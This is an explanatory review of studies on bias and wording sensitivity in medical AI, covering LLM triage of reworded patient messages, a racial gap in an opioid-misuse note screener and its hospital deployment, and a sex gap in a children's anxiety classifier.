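*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) replaced the students with ten physicians who had an average of 12 years of experience. Its benchmark has 6,232 scenarios, each presenting a case in either its original wording or a reworded form. The physicians made 7,356 annotations on 2,454 of these scenarios, and again nobody read two versions of the same case. The correct answer to each question was the majority vote of three physicians who read the original text.

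The researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1-32B, MedGemma-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B. They kept four of the earlier rewrites, two that changed the patient's sex and two that changed the tone, and dropped those that altered typing. GPT-4o wrote the new versions under stricter instructions, which allowed at most one or two intensifiers or hedges per sentence.

On the original texts, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. When the tone was colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9 points. MedGemma-27B's accuracy never fell by more than 3.6 points, but it was the least accurate model on the original texts.

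The physicians' accuracy fell too. The researchers changed the tone only in the cancer messages and Reddit posts, so the fairest comparison is within those two sets.

| Average accuracy | Original | Colourful tone |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, Reddit posts | 88.1% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o, Reddit posts | 89.9% | 79.8% |
| Physicians, cancer messages | 89.9% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o, cancer messages | 90.8% | 80.5% |

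When the texts were reworded, the physicians' scores fell by about 5 points and GPT-4o's by about 10. Some of the physicians' drop comes from the scoring method. Each physician's own vote helped decide the correct answers for the original texts, which raised their score on those texts, but other physicians had already set the answers for the reworded ones.

A rewrite might also have changed the case itself, which would make different advice reasonable. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority decision was the same before and after rewriting. The table shows the change in accuracy on those cases, in percentage points, averaged over the four rewrites.

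| | Average | Visit | Test or referral | Manage at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −2.5 | −3.4 | −4.6 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −6.0 | −2.6 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −16.3 | −15.6 | −6.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −22.5 | −19.5 | −0.7 |

(The paper's own summary prints −12.5 for DeepSeek-R1-32B on visits. Its detailed results give −22.5, the only value that fits the average of −14.2.)

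The physicians' figure is close to zero largely because of how the researchers chose the cases, so it is not separate evidence that physicians ignore wording. The models' figures are more informative: GPT-4o's average of −3.6 combines small losses from changing the patient's sex with larger losses from changing the tone. With colourful tone alone, it lost about 5.4 points on these cases, so roughly half of its original 10-point fall remains when the physicians' decision holds steady.

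DeepSeek-R1-32B's result is harder to interpret. On visits it lost 21 to 24 points under every rewrite, whether the change was from "he" to "she" or from a calm tone to an excited one. Similar losses from such different changes suggest that the model was reacting to something the rewritten texts had in common, rather than to sex or tone as such. It was also weak at the task even on the original texts, where it scored 78.1%. Always giving the more common answer would have scored about 84 to 85%.

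### Too little care or too much?

*Sense and Sensitivity* reports that most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and that rewriting patients' messages often made this worse. *The Medium is the Message* had reported that rewriting led models to recommend less care. The findings are compatible because the studies used different baselines and counted different errors.

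The earlier study compared each model with itself. Its main error measure counted patients who lost care they needed, and it had no matching measure for patients who gained care they did not need. The later study compared models with physicians and counted both errors, calling missed care "harm" and unnecessary care "overburden".

A model can do worse on both measures at once. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients need a visit. Before the messages are rewritten, a model recommends visits for 58 of those 60 patients and 10 of the other 40. Afterwards, it recommends visits for 54 of the 60 and 18 of the 40. At least four patients have wrongly lost a visit, which counts as harm by the first study's measure, and unnecessary visits have increased by eight, which counts by the second's. Total visits rise from 68 to 72, even though more patients who need a visit stay at home.

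The consumer tool ChatGPT Health shows the same combination of under-triage and over-triage. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a test of LLM advice to patients, cites a study in which the tool under-triaged 51.6% of clear emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of cases that patients could have managed at home.

The first study also shows signs that rewording can lead models to recommend more care. Colourful language increased changes in testing decisions by 6.9 points, but reductions in testing by only 1.1 points. If both figures are shares of all cases, as the paper's definitions suggest, most of those changes were towards more testing. Gourabathina and colleagues wanted to show that wording changes the advice, and they warned against assuming that a given rewrite would always change it in the same direction.

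In two examples from the physician benchmark, the patient's message was rewritten in an uncertain tone. In one, a patient has stomach pain after a spicy lunch. Physicians saw no need for tests in either version. None of the five models recommended tests for the original message, but all five did after the rewrite. In the other, a cancer patient has had trouble swallowing for a week. Physicians recommended a visit and tests for both versions, but four of the five models stopped recommending either after the rewrite.

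The reference labels also differed. The first study's labels came from clinicians' replies, which were written to help the patient and may not settle all three questions, while the physicians in the benchmark had to answer each one. The models wrote full replies in the first study but answered yes or no in the benchmark. The models and the rewrites were different too, so it is unknown how much each difference contributed to the contrast.

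### Objections to the rewrites

No patient wrote these messages, so a model may be reacting to an LLM's caricature of an anxious patient. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study by another team that used similar rewrites, states that its rewrites do not represent any real patient's speech. The rewriting can also introduce errors. In the MIT group's printed example of a message meant to have no sex markers, the woman's record still has a line for gender, and it reads "male".

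The typing changes avoid the quirks of LLM-written text, but they don't closely resemble the writing of people with limited English, who choose different words and build sentences differently rather than scattering random letters through fluent prose. The typo results are good evidence that untidy text affects models' responses, but much weaker evidence about how models treat people who speak English as a second language.

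The MIT researchers accept much of this. They checked the first study's rewrites by hand, list machine-generated text as a limitation in all three papers, and plan to use wording from real people. Until someone does, the size of the effect on real patients is unknown.

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, tested wording more thoroughly, although an LLM wrote their texts too. The LLM retold 1,000 exam cases in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices, one shaped by money and work worries and the other by family and tradition. Three physicians checked 300 of the retellings and found no missing or altered facts. All 12 models were less accurate with the patients' voices, by 9.6 points on average. But the patients' versions were more than twice as long, and most added some clinically relevant detail. The gap in accuracy did not depend on length or the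 amount of added detail, but Singh and colleagues don't claim that voice alone caused it.

Another objection is that tone can carry medical information. The cancer patient who had "difficulty swallowing" in the original had "some difficulty swallowing" in the rewrite, and a nurse could reasonably read that as a milder problem. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models update their judgements as evidence arrives, treats style as something a model should use. An anxious patient may exaggerate the same condition that a dismissive one plays down, so the model has to recognise the style and correct for it. By that standard, a good model would notice an excited tone and still assign the same urgency as it would without that tone.

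Some rewrites may be medically relevant, so the researchers look at the cases where the physicians did not change their decision and check whether the models changed their advice. This is a sensible test, but as they acknowledge, it can't prove that two versions are equivalent. A physician may be more worried by the second version and still give the same answer, because the only choices are yes and no.

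The filter also removed many cases. For the question about managing at home, the physicians' majority decision changed in about a quarter of the colourful rewrites. Different physicians read each version, so some of those changes reflect ordinary disagreement between doctors. The study doesn't show how many, because no second group of physicians read the original texts.

Finally, these studies did not test the newest models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o have several successors, and the open models are small or old by current standards. The MedPerturb researchers call their work preliminary and have published the data so that others can test newer models. More accurate models may not be more stable, since GPT-4o was the most accurate model on the original texts in the later benchmark and still lost 10 points when the texts were rewritten in a colourful tone.

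More recent tests suggest that the wider problem remains, though none repeats the MIT experiments. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the same report of headache, blurred vision and nausea in six languages. The model recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs in English and Arabic but never in Japanese or Hindi, although its severity scores were nearly identical in every language. When Wong translated the Japanese version back into English, the rate returned to about the English level, so poor translation was not the cause. Stating that the patient was in the United States raised the rate for non-English messages by up to 76.7 percentage points.

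The model apparently treated the language as a clue to the patient's country. That might be reasonable for someone writing from Tokyo, but a Japanese speaker in Boston could miss a warning that an English-speaking neighbour would get. The experiment used only one set of symptoms, with 30 runs per condition, so the exact rates may not hold for other complaints.

Telling a model to ignore style does not seem to help much. When Singh and colleagues tried this, the gap between voices shrank by only 14%, mostly because the models got worse at the clinician's version. Having the model first rewrite the patient's account as a clinical note, then answer from the note alone, worked better. This cut the gap from 9.8 points to 4.7 and raised accuracy on the patients' versions by 3.9 points. However, the rewritten notes sometimes contained plausible details that the patient had never mentioned. Tang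 and his co-authors proposed a similar method for portal messages.

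## Screening hospital notes for opioid misuse

Clinicians' notes are more uniform than patients' messages, but a classifier that reads notes can still miss more cases in one group than in another. The clearest example is a screener for opioid misuse, defined as taking heroin or taking prescription opioids for reasons other than those prescribed. Researchers built the screener at Loyola University Medical Center near Chicago, tested it at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago, and audited it for racial bias. They then trained a successor, which UW Hospital in Wisconsin put into use.

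When screening misses opioid misuse, a patient can lose the chance to start treatment during a hospital stay. *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment*, from the UW School of Medicine and Public Health, links leaving the hospital before seeing an addiction specialist to a tenfold increase in overdose rates. *A fairness framework for natural language processing in substance use disorders* (Zhu, Mitragotri and Tamang, 2026) reports that overdoses killed nearly 70,000 people in the year to December 2025.

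### From notes to a risk score

The original classifier, like its successor in Wisconsin, uses codes for medical concepts as its input. "Heroin abuse" and eight synonyms share one code, while "history of heroin abuse" has another. The classifier is a type of neural network that detects informative patterns in a sequence. It takes the codes from a hospital stay and returns a score between 0 and 1.

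The codes leave out much of what the clinician wrote. The software that assigns them has an optional module for recognising negation, but *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* reports that the Wisconsin team did not use it. "Denies heroin use" could therefore produce the same code as "heroin use", and the network would have to use the other codes to distinguish them.

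The researchers trained the original classifier on 63,301 notes from Loyola. They deliberately chose many patients with risk factors, so about a third of the sample misused opioids. *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier* describes the test at Rush, where misuse was far rarer. Nurses there asked patients a single question about drug use in the past year, and those who screened positive then answered a ten-item questionnaire. The answers supplied the reference labels and were not part of the classifier's input.

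The classifier ranked patients very well, giving a random patient with opioid misuse a higher score than a random patient without it about 99% of the time. But the scores were too high for Rush's patients. At the best threshold, the classifier caught 98% of cases, but only 37% of its flags were correct.

The researchers then recalibrated the scores, replacing each one with an estimate based on how often patients with similar scores had reported misuse. This made the scores usable as risks, but it kept the patients in the same order, so it could not make the classifier better at distinguishing patients who reported misuse from those who did not. The table shows the results at four thresholds after recalibration. The counts are approximate and come from applying the published rates to the 628 hospital stays with reported opioid misuse.

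| Threshold | Cases caught | Cases missed | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 352 | 276 | 77 |
| 0.50 | 490 | 138 | 191 |
| 0.42 | 509 | 119 | 218 |
| 0.35 | 540 | 88 | 266 |

Some of the flags counted as false may have been correct. A reviewer read the charts of 1,081 stays that the classifier had flagged before recalibration but the questionnaire had not, and judged opioid misuse at least probable in 533. But for 345 of those, the evidence was misuse recorded in the past, and the reviewer's criteria counted patients in remission as probable cases.

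### The audit

Thompson and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier*, tested the original classifier on the 1,000 patients in its Loyola dataset and on 53,974 from the second health system. They compared false negative rates for Black, Hispanic, White and other patients. To see how much of a difference chance might explain, they used bootstrapping, drawing many random samples from the same data, with some patients appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculating the rate for each sample. The middle 95% of these rates gives a confidence interval.

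The classifier missed 32% of true cases among Black patients and 17% among White patients (its false negative rates). At Rush, non-Hispanic Black patients accounted for 336 of the 628 stays with opioid misuse. If the audit's rates applied there, the classifier would miss about 108 of those 336 stays, compared with about 57 at the rate for White patients.

The Black patients the classifier missed were also sicker. They had higher risk scores for readmission and death than the White patients it missed, and a higher risk of death than the Black patients it flagged. Thompson and colleagues did not establish why. One plausible reason is that doctors write mostly about the emergency when a patient is very ill, and a note that never mentions drugs contains little evidence of misuse.

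The measured gap also depends on what patients were willing to tell a nurse. At Rush, a patient who concealed opioid misuse on the questionnaire did not count as a case. If the same patient also concealed it from the doctor, the classifier would probably miss it, and the miss would not count as an error. *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management* (Frimpong and Hlormenu, 2026) notes that people underreport drug use because they fear judgement, legal trouble, or losing a job or custody of a child. If those fears differ between groups, the true gap could be larger or smaller than 15 points.

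### Why the same words did not mean the same errors

The researchers also checked which terms most affected the scores. HealthITAnalytics' *Machine Learning, Natural Language Processing Addresses Bias* reports that they used LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simpler model around it, and averaged the results for each racial group. "Heroin" and "substance abuse" were among the top terms in every group.

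The classifier could have the same top terms for both groups and still miss more patients in one of them. A list of top terms shows what raises a score when a term is present, but gives little information about how often the term is missing. Suppose a classifier flags every patient whose notes mention heroin and no one else. If the notes mention it for 83 of every 100 White patients with opioid misuse and 68 of every 100 Black patients with opioid misuse, the false negative rates will be 0.17 and 0.32, even though "heroin" is the top term in both groups.

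Newer models can also miss what notes don't state outright. *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs* describes a test on discharge summaries from an Australian hospital. The best model identified 88% of the patients under 52 who injected drugs but only 54% of those aged 52 or older, though the estimate for older patients was imprecise (confidence interval 33% to 71%). In the errors the researchers examined, Llama-3 often missed injecting drug use that the notes described subtly or indirectly.

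### Recalibration and separate thresholds

Thompson and colleagues recalibrated the classifier after training and report that this eliminated the gap in false negative rates, with minimal changes in the other error rates. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.50 and, of 100 Black patients with opioid misuse, 68 score above it, 15 score between 0.35 and 0.50, and 17 score below 0.35. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 for Black patients would identify the 15 patients in the middle group and reduce the false negative rate from 0.32 to 0.17.

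Recalibrating the scores for Black patients can have the same effect. The hospital looks at Black patients who score around 0.35 and counts how many misuse opioids. If half of them do, the classifier has been understating their risk, and recalibration raises their score to 0.50. The threshold stays the same, and the same 15 patients now reach it.

Recalibrating the scores and lowering the threshold for Black patients can flag the same people, but recalibration is easier to defend because it corrects scores that were wrong. If the scores were already right, the lower threshold would treat patients at equal risk differently, which is the usual objection to separate thresholds.

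Either way, patients without opioid misuse who score between 0.35 and 0.50 also get flagged. In the Rush data, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.35 for everyone would catch about 50 more cases and add about 75 false flags. The false positive rate would rise only from roughly 0.36% to 0.50%, because more than 53,000 stays involved no reported misuse. Thompson and colleagues found no substantial rise in false positives, but when a condition is this rare, even a tiny rise in the rate can add more false flags than true ones.

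Recalibration does not always work. When researchers audited a similar classifier for unhealthy alcohol use, they found that it underestimated risk for Hispanic trauma patients compared with White ones. On medical and surgical wards, it underestimated risk for Black patients compared with White patients, and for patients aged 18 to 44 compared with older ones. The researchers tried shifting the scores, rescaling them, and doing both, but the gaps narrowed little or not at all. These adjustments help only if they raise missed patients' scores above the threshold, and patients whose notes barely mention alcohol may score too low for that.

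In *Mitigating Sociodemographic Bias in Opioid Use Disorder Prediction*, Yaseliani, Noor-E-Alam and Hasan (2024) built the correction into the development of a model that predicts opioid use disorder from national survey answers instead of notes. Frimpong and Hlormenu report that the correction meaningfully reduced racial disparities, but that few new opioid models get any fairness assessment.

### The successor's errors

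The hospital in Wisconsin installed SMART-AI, not the classifier that Thompson and colleagues had audited. Afshar, Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe SMART-AI in *Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm*. They trained it on 54,915 hospital stays at Rush. It scores the notes from a patient's first 24 hours separately for alcohol, opioid and other drug misuse. On 16,917 stays from 2020, it identified 87% of opioid misuse cases, and 76% of its opioid flags were correct.

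The racial gap in missed cases seemed to have closed overall, with false negative rates of 0.18 for Black patients and 0.19 for White patients. These rates combine all three kinds of misuse, so they cannot show whether the gap closed for opioids. SMART-AI caught 77% of alcohol cases and 60% of cases involving other drugs, and the mix of cases differed between groups. About half of the White patients with misuse misused only alcohol, compared with about a third of the Black patients. An opposite gap in missed alcohol cases could hide a gap in missed opioid cases.

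The false flags differed more clearly. Among Black patients, 29% of flags were wrong, compared with 22% among White patients. Afshar and colleagues describe the false positive rates as similar, at 3% or less in every group. Calculations from their table, however, show that SMART-AI wrongly flagged about 149 of 5,745 stays by Black patients without misuse (2.6%) and about 81 of 5,803 by White patients without misuse (1.4%), so the rate for Black patients was nearly twice as high. Misuse was somewhat more common among Black patients, but that alone would have raised their false positive rate by only about a quarter if the flags had been equally reliable in both groups.

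The researchers thought SMART-AI might be overestimating risk for Black patients, and wrote that the methods from the 2021 audit "could be considered before deployment". Copying that audit's correction would have been a mistake, because it was meant to flag more Black patients and could have added to SMART-AI's false flags. A hospital would have to measure SMART-AI's errors and work out a new correction, preferably for each substance separately.

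### The cost of a false flag

In principle, a false flag does little harm, because a clinician can read the alert, ask the patient a few questions and dismiss it. Afshar and colleagues intended a SMART-AI flag to lead to a second, confirmatory screen. Since a missed patient may later overdose, it seems reasonable to accept several false flags for each additional case found.

But a label of opioid misuse can harm a patient even if the follow-up screen is negative. In Wisconsin, anyone who opens the chart sees the alert "This patient is at High Risk for Opioid Misuse". A doctor who believes it may hesitate to give opioids to someone in severe pain, or may read an ordinary request for pain relief as drug-seeking, and the patient may not know why. *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier* warns that mislabelling people this way "can be highly stigmatizing" and calls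 for more bias assessment before anyone deploys the tool.

Patients taking opioids as prescribed are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged. In the Australian study, the LLM labelled 27 patients who were taking prescription opioids for pain as misusing them. An old entry in the record may also lead a classifier to flag someone who stopped using heroin years ago, and the reviewer at Rush would have counted many such flags as correct.

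A false flag can also stay in a patient's record after the alert if a doctor copies the warning into a note. Later readers will then see it as part of the patient's history, and stigmatizing notes can affect other models' outputs too. The Wisconsin system recalculates a patient's score from all the notes available so far, so a note that repeats the warning could help trigger the next one.

Fear of such labels may make patients less open. Frimpong and Hlormenu cite a survey of 357 patients in which those who reported stigma were less willing to share information about their substance use outside the place where they usually received treatment. If Black patients get more false flags, they have more reason to withhold information, and their notes will then contain less of the evidence the classifier needs to find true cases.

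### The hospital trial

Before turning on the alerts, the Wisconsin team tested SMART-AI on 100 hospital stays. It caught 93% of the opioid misuse cases (confidence interval 66% to 99%). An interval that wide is consistent with a sample of about 14 true cases, which is too few to compare racial groups. The team used a threshold of 0.05 for every patient, and they describe no adjustment by race in their account of the deployment.

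*Clinical implementation of AI-based screening for risk for opioid use disorder* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) compares March to October 2023, when the screener's alerts were on, with the same months of 2021 and 2022, when doctors decided without them whether to call the addiction team. The study covered 51,760 hospital stays. Patients were not randomly assigned to the screener, so other changes between those years could also have affected the results.

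The addiction team saw 1.35% of hospitalized adults before the alerts began and 1.51% afterwards. After adjustment for patient characteristics, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers set out to show only that consultations would not fall, which is a modest test because doctors could still refer patients themselves. The share of patients who received medication for opioid use disorder was 0.76% before and 0.71% after.

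*Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults*, the preprint of the trial, reports that the system issued 4,328 alerts during 157 hospital stays, with a median of ten per stay. Staff dismissed about nine in ten without giving a reason. Only 34 of the 267 consultations in 2023 came directly through an alert. At least 110 of the consultations were for patients who had no alert, but SMART-AI did not necessarily miss them, because the hospital had excluded some patients from the alerts.

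The most widely quoted result is that patients who saw the addiction team in 2023 had 47% lower odds of readmission within 30 days than patients who saw it in 2021 or 2022. The readmission rates were 7.9% and 13.7%, respectively. UW School of Medicine and Public Health attributed the improvement to patients "identified for addiction medicine referrals by AI screening", but most of the 2023 group had not reached the team through an alert.

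Those 34 patients could not account for the whole improvement. The researchers estimated about 16 fewer readmissions than expected. At the earlier rate, 34 patients would have had about five readmissions, so even if none of them had returned to hospital, about 11 of the 16 would remain unexplained. The researchers suggest that repeated alerts reminded doctors of patients' needs, which might have led them to make referrals outside the alert. The addiction team may also have been seeing patients who were less likely to return anyway. Frimpong and Hlormenu treat the result as an association, not as proof that the screener worked.

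Among all hospitalized adults, the odds of readmission did not change. This is weak evidence against a benefit, because 16 fewer readmissions would be hard to detect among about 17,600 hospital stays.

The trial does not show whether the screener worked equally well across racial groups. The supplement to *Clinical implementation of AI-based screening for risk for opioid use disorder* includes race only as a characteristic the researchers adjusted for. White patients had 2.00 times the odds of an addiction consultation, and Black patients 1.62 times, compared with patients whose race was mixed, other or unknown. These figures combine the years with and without alerts and do not show how many patients in each group needed a consultation. Frimpong and Hlormenu say fairness audits support the screener, but the 2021 audit tested its predecessor, and the 2022 check combined three kinds of substance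 misuse at a hospital in another state.

For a more informative comparison, the trial's protocol had proposed running SMART-AI on the earlier records to find the patients it would have flagged. The researchers would then compare how many of them saw the addiction team with how many flagged patients did in 2023. Splitting that result by race would show whether alerts led to care equally often. To find missed cases, the hospital would also have to question or review a sample of patients whom SMART-AI had not flagged. The hospital's AI committee planned to check the tool's fairness every quarter, but the trial results include no such check.

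## Detecting anxiety in children's medical records

Developers can also change the text a classifier learns from, rather than recalibrate its scores after training. Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) tried this in *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, with a model that predicts which children will receive an anxiety diagnosis. The model missed more girls than boys. Boys' notes were longer and used different words, and the researchers thought this explained the gap, so they edited the training notes and retrained the model. The gap narrowed, but the results only weakly support their explanation, and the model did not always find more girls when the gap narrowed.

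### Cases and controls

The records come from Cincinnati Children's Hospital Medical Center and cover about 1.3 million patients and 63 million notes, from January 2009 to March 2022. A child counted as a case if their record ever contained one of 32 diagnostic codes, including those for separation anxiety, phobias and panic disorder. For each case, the researchers chose a control of the same sex, born within 30 days of the case, who had also used the hospital in the 18 months before the case's diagnosis. The control had no anxiety diagnosis by that date but might receive one later.

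The researchers used only notes written before the first anxiety diagnosis, so the classifier had to predict whether a clinician would later record one. They trained a separate model for each age at diagnosis (5, 8, 10, 12 and 15). Each model started from Clinical-BigBird, a language model pretrained on clinical text, and received up to 25 recent progress notes and phone records per child. It flagged children whose estimated probability of a later anxiety diagnosis was at least 50%.

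Because of the matching, half the girls and half the boys were cases, so differences in prevalence cannot explain a gap in error rates between them. But the matched sample doesn't show how the classifier would perform in a clinic, where far fewer than half of children have anxiety. *Does intervening to improve early academic adversity impact later mental health* (2026) found that 7.2% of girls and 2.8% of boys in Wales had a first anxiety diagnosis between the ages of 13 and 18. Among 1,000 girls at that rate, the Cincinnati model for age 15 would flag about 32 of the 72 with a diagnosis and about 223 of the 928 without one, so only about one flag in eight would be correct.

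### The gap between girls and boys

The preprint reports that the classifier's accuracy was 4 percentage points lower for girls than for boys, and its false negative rate was 9 points higher. On average, the classifier missed 45% of the girls and 36% of the boys who later received a diagnosis, so these girls were about a quarter more likely to be missed.

These results are averages over all five ages, although the preprint's abstract describes them as results for adolescents. *Communications Medicine* published the study in March 2026. The hospital's announcement, *International Team Advances Fairer, More Accurate AI for Children with Anxiety*, includes neither figure. It says the gap is largest in adolescence, but in the preprint the gap was just as large at age 5.

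| Age at diagnosis | Boys missed | Girls missed | Gap (points) | Extra words in boys' notes | Vocabulary overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 37% | 13 | 696 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 58% | 62% | 4 | 755 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 28% | 36% | 8 | 732 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 28% | 36% | 8 | 505 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 42% | 55% | 13 | 27 | 0.42 |

Vocabulary overlap is the number of words that appear in both sexes' notes, divided by the number that appear in either.

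The models were weak for both sexes, with an average accuracy of 61%, when guessing would have given 50%. The preprint's results have no confidence intervals, and each test set held only about 850 to 1,280 children, so the 4-point gap at age 8 could easily be chance. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the models missed more girls than boys at every age. When the researchers deleted a random fifth of the training sentences and retrained the models, the average gap stayed at about 10 points.

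The cause of the gap differed by age. At ages 5 and 12, the classifier missed more girls than boys but wrongly flagged fewer, which suggests that it generally gave girls lower scores. Recalibration might have fixed much of that. At age 10, it both missed more girls and wrongly flagged more of them, 51% compared with 37% of boys. Lowering the threshold for girls would have reduced the misses but added more false flags.

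### Did the notes cause the gap?

Ive and colleagues found that boys' notes were about 540 words longer on average than girls', and that the two sexes' notes shared only about half their vocabulary. At age 5, girls' notes came mostly from general, developmental and behavioural paediatrics, while boys' notes often came from specialist departments such as neurology and gastroenterology, which may write notes differently.

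The researchers inferred that these differences led the classifier to miss more girls. Their own results are evidence against the simplest explanation, that girls' shorter notes gave the classifier less information. Each model read only the first 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a child's combined notes, about 730 words for either sex, so most of the extra text in boys' notes never reached the model. The gap also doesn't rise and fall with the difference in length. It was 13 points at age 15, when boys' notes were only 27 words longer, but 4 points at age 8, when they were 755 words longer.

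Differences in vocabulary fit the results better, since the overlap between the words in girls' and boys' notes was lowest at ages 5 and 15, where the gap was widest. But overlap also depends on how many children are in each group, because the larger group's notes contain more rare words, misspellings and names that the smaller group's notes lack. Girls made up 36% of the children at age 5 and 69% at age 15, the two most uneven splits, and 55% at age 12, where the overlap was highest. The uneven numbers may explain much of the pattern, but not why the classifier missed more girls at age 15, when it had more than twice as many girls as boys to learn from.

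Differences in wording may also reflect differences in symptoms. *Sex differences in documented clinical features of memory clinic patients* (2026) found that letters about women recorded stress about 2.4 times as often as letters about men, while men's letters more often mentioned getting angry easily. The researchers could not tell whether the symptoms themselves differed or only what patients mentioned and clinicians wrote down. The same uncertainty applies to the children in Cincinnati. A fairer test of the documentation theory would compare girls and boys with similar symptoms at the same clinic.

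Another possible explanation is that the classifier was partly recognising children whose clinicians were already writing about anxiety. For children it confidently labelled as cases, the words that most influenced it often included "anxiety", "depression" and "mood". For controls, they included "eye", "glasses" and "hearing". Clinicians may have written about anxiety sooner or more plainly for boys. The preprint does not test this explanation.

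### Rewriting the training text

The repair had two steps. First, a program scored each word by how often it appeared in a child's notes and how rare it was in everyone else's, so "myopia" would score higher than "the". The program averaged the scores in each sentence and deleted the lowest-scoring 20% of sentences. Second, it replaced names with labels such as "person1" and gendered pronouns with neutral ones.

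| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Emma came in with her mother. She reported stomach aches before school. She refused to eat in the cafeteria. She woke at night worrying about fires. She will come back if needed. |
| After filtering | Emma came in with her mother. She reported stomach aches before school. She refused to eat in the cafeteria. She woke at night worrying about fires. |
| After neutral wording | Person1 came in with their mother. They reported stomach aches before school. They refused to eat in the cafeteria. They woke at night worrying about fires. |

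The researchers trained new models on the edited notes and tested them on unedited ones. A hospital using this method would therefore not have to edit a child's notes before running the classifier.

The widely quoted reduction of "up to 27%" refers to the gap between girls' and boys' false negative rates. Filtering alone reduced the average gap of about 9 percentage points by 2.4 points. The false negative rate for girls fell from about 45% to 42%, not by 27%. Replacing names and pronouns without filtering slightly widened the gap.

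| Age at diagnosis | Boys missed, before and after filtering | Girls missed, before and after filtering | Gap, before and after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% → 34% | 37% → 36% | 13 → 2 |
| 8 | 58% → 42% | 62% → 42% | 4 → 0 |
| 10 | 28% → 27% | 36% → 41% | 8 → 14 |
| 12 | 28% → 39% | 36% → 48% | 8 → 9 |
| 15 | 42% → 36% | 55% → 43% | 13 → 7 |

At age 5, the gap nearly disappeared because the classifier missed more boys, while girls barely benefited. At age 10, the gap grew. At age 15, the classifier missed fewer children of both sexes, but the share of children without a diagnosis whom it wrongly flagged rose from 24% to 35% for girls and from 26% to 44% for boys. Lowering the threshold would have had a similar effect.

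Filtering reduced overall accuracy by about 1 point. Combining both steps left accuracy at about 61% and narrowed the average gap by 2.2 points. The classifier then missed 49% of girls and 42% of boys with anxiety, more than before the changes, but it also wrongly flagged fewer children, especially girls.

Cincinnati Children's also reports improved confidence in predictions. In the preprint, the share of scores between 40% and 60%, which the researchers counted as uncertain, fell from about 27% to 15% with both steps. The models became more confident but not more accurate, so a doctor could easily give their scores too much weight. Ive and colleagues left calibration for later work.

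An earlier attempt to correct a text classifier had a similar drawback. In *Gender Bias When Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Anorexia Nervosa* (2023), Solans Noguero, Ramírez-Cifuentes and colleagues studied software that looked for signs of anorexia in Spanish-language tweets. Its inputs included words associated with suicide risk, but it did not predict suicide risk or use medical records. They reported false negative rates of 0.082 for female users and 0.005 for male users. The male rate is uncertain because only 50 male users had signs of anorexia, and 0.5% of 50 is less than one person.

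The model chosen for repair had miss rates of 13.6% for female users and 1.2% for male users. The most effective correction, which gave some training examples more weight than others, lowered the female rate to 11.1% but raised the male rate to 4.0%. About half of the narrowing of the gap therefore came from missing more male users.

Female users made up 72% of the anorexia cases, so a shortage of female examples could not explain the gap there either. Four of the five human experts who labelled the tweets also did worse on female users, so the difficulty was not only in the software. Solans Noguero and colleagues suggest that women often write about food and dieting whether or not they have an eating disorder, which makes those words less useful for identifying cases. Something similar could happen in children's notes if clinicians mention worry or stomach aches for many girls who are never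 diagnosed with anxiety.

### What rewriting can remove

Neutral pronouns can make a note ambiguous. "She said she was afraid to sleep alone" becomes "They said they were afraid to sleep alone", which could describe the child, a parent or both. Removing sex from a model's input also removes useful clinical information, since anxiety diagnoses are much more common in teenage girls than in teenage boys. The matched design hid this drawback because sex did not help predict who was a case.

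Removing more words increases the risk that a classifier will lose predictive power. In *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021) deleted the words that most distinguished women's hospital notes from men's, including medical terms such as "hysterectomy" as well as words like "she" and "husband". Most of their classifiers for ten common conditions kept much of their predictive power even after heavy deletion. The classifier for urinary tract infection, which is more common in women, lost all of it, though it had been the weakest to begin with.

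Deleting only the obvious words may not hide a patient's sex. When Minot and colleagues removed 20 gendered words, a model that had guessed patients' sex almost perfectly did no better than chance after one round of training, but after ten rounds it had recovered most of its accuracy from other clues. This may help explain why replacing names and pronouns did so little in Cincinnati, since words like "cheerleading" or a mention of periods would still be in the notes.

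French text is harder to make gender-neutral because many adjectives and job titles show a person's sex. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) therefore reduced French hospital notes to short lists of facts, many recorded only as "yes" or "no", at the risk of losing some information.

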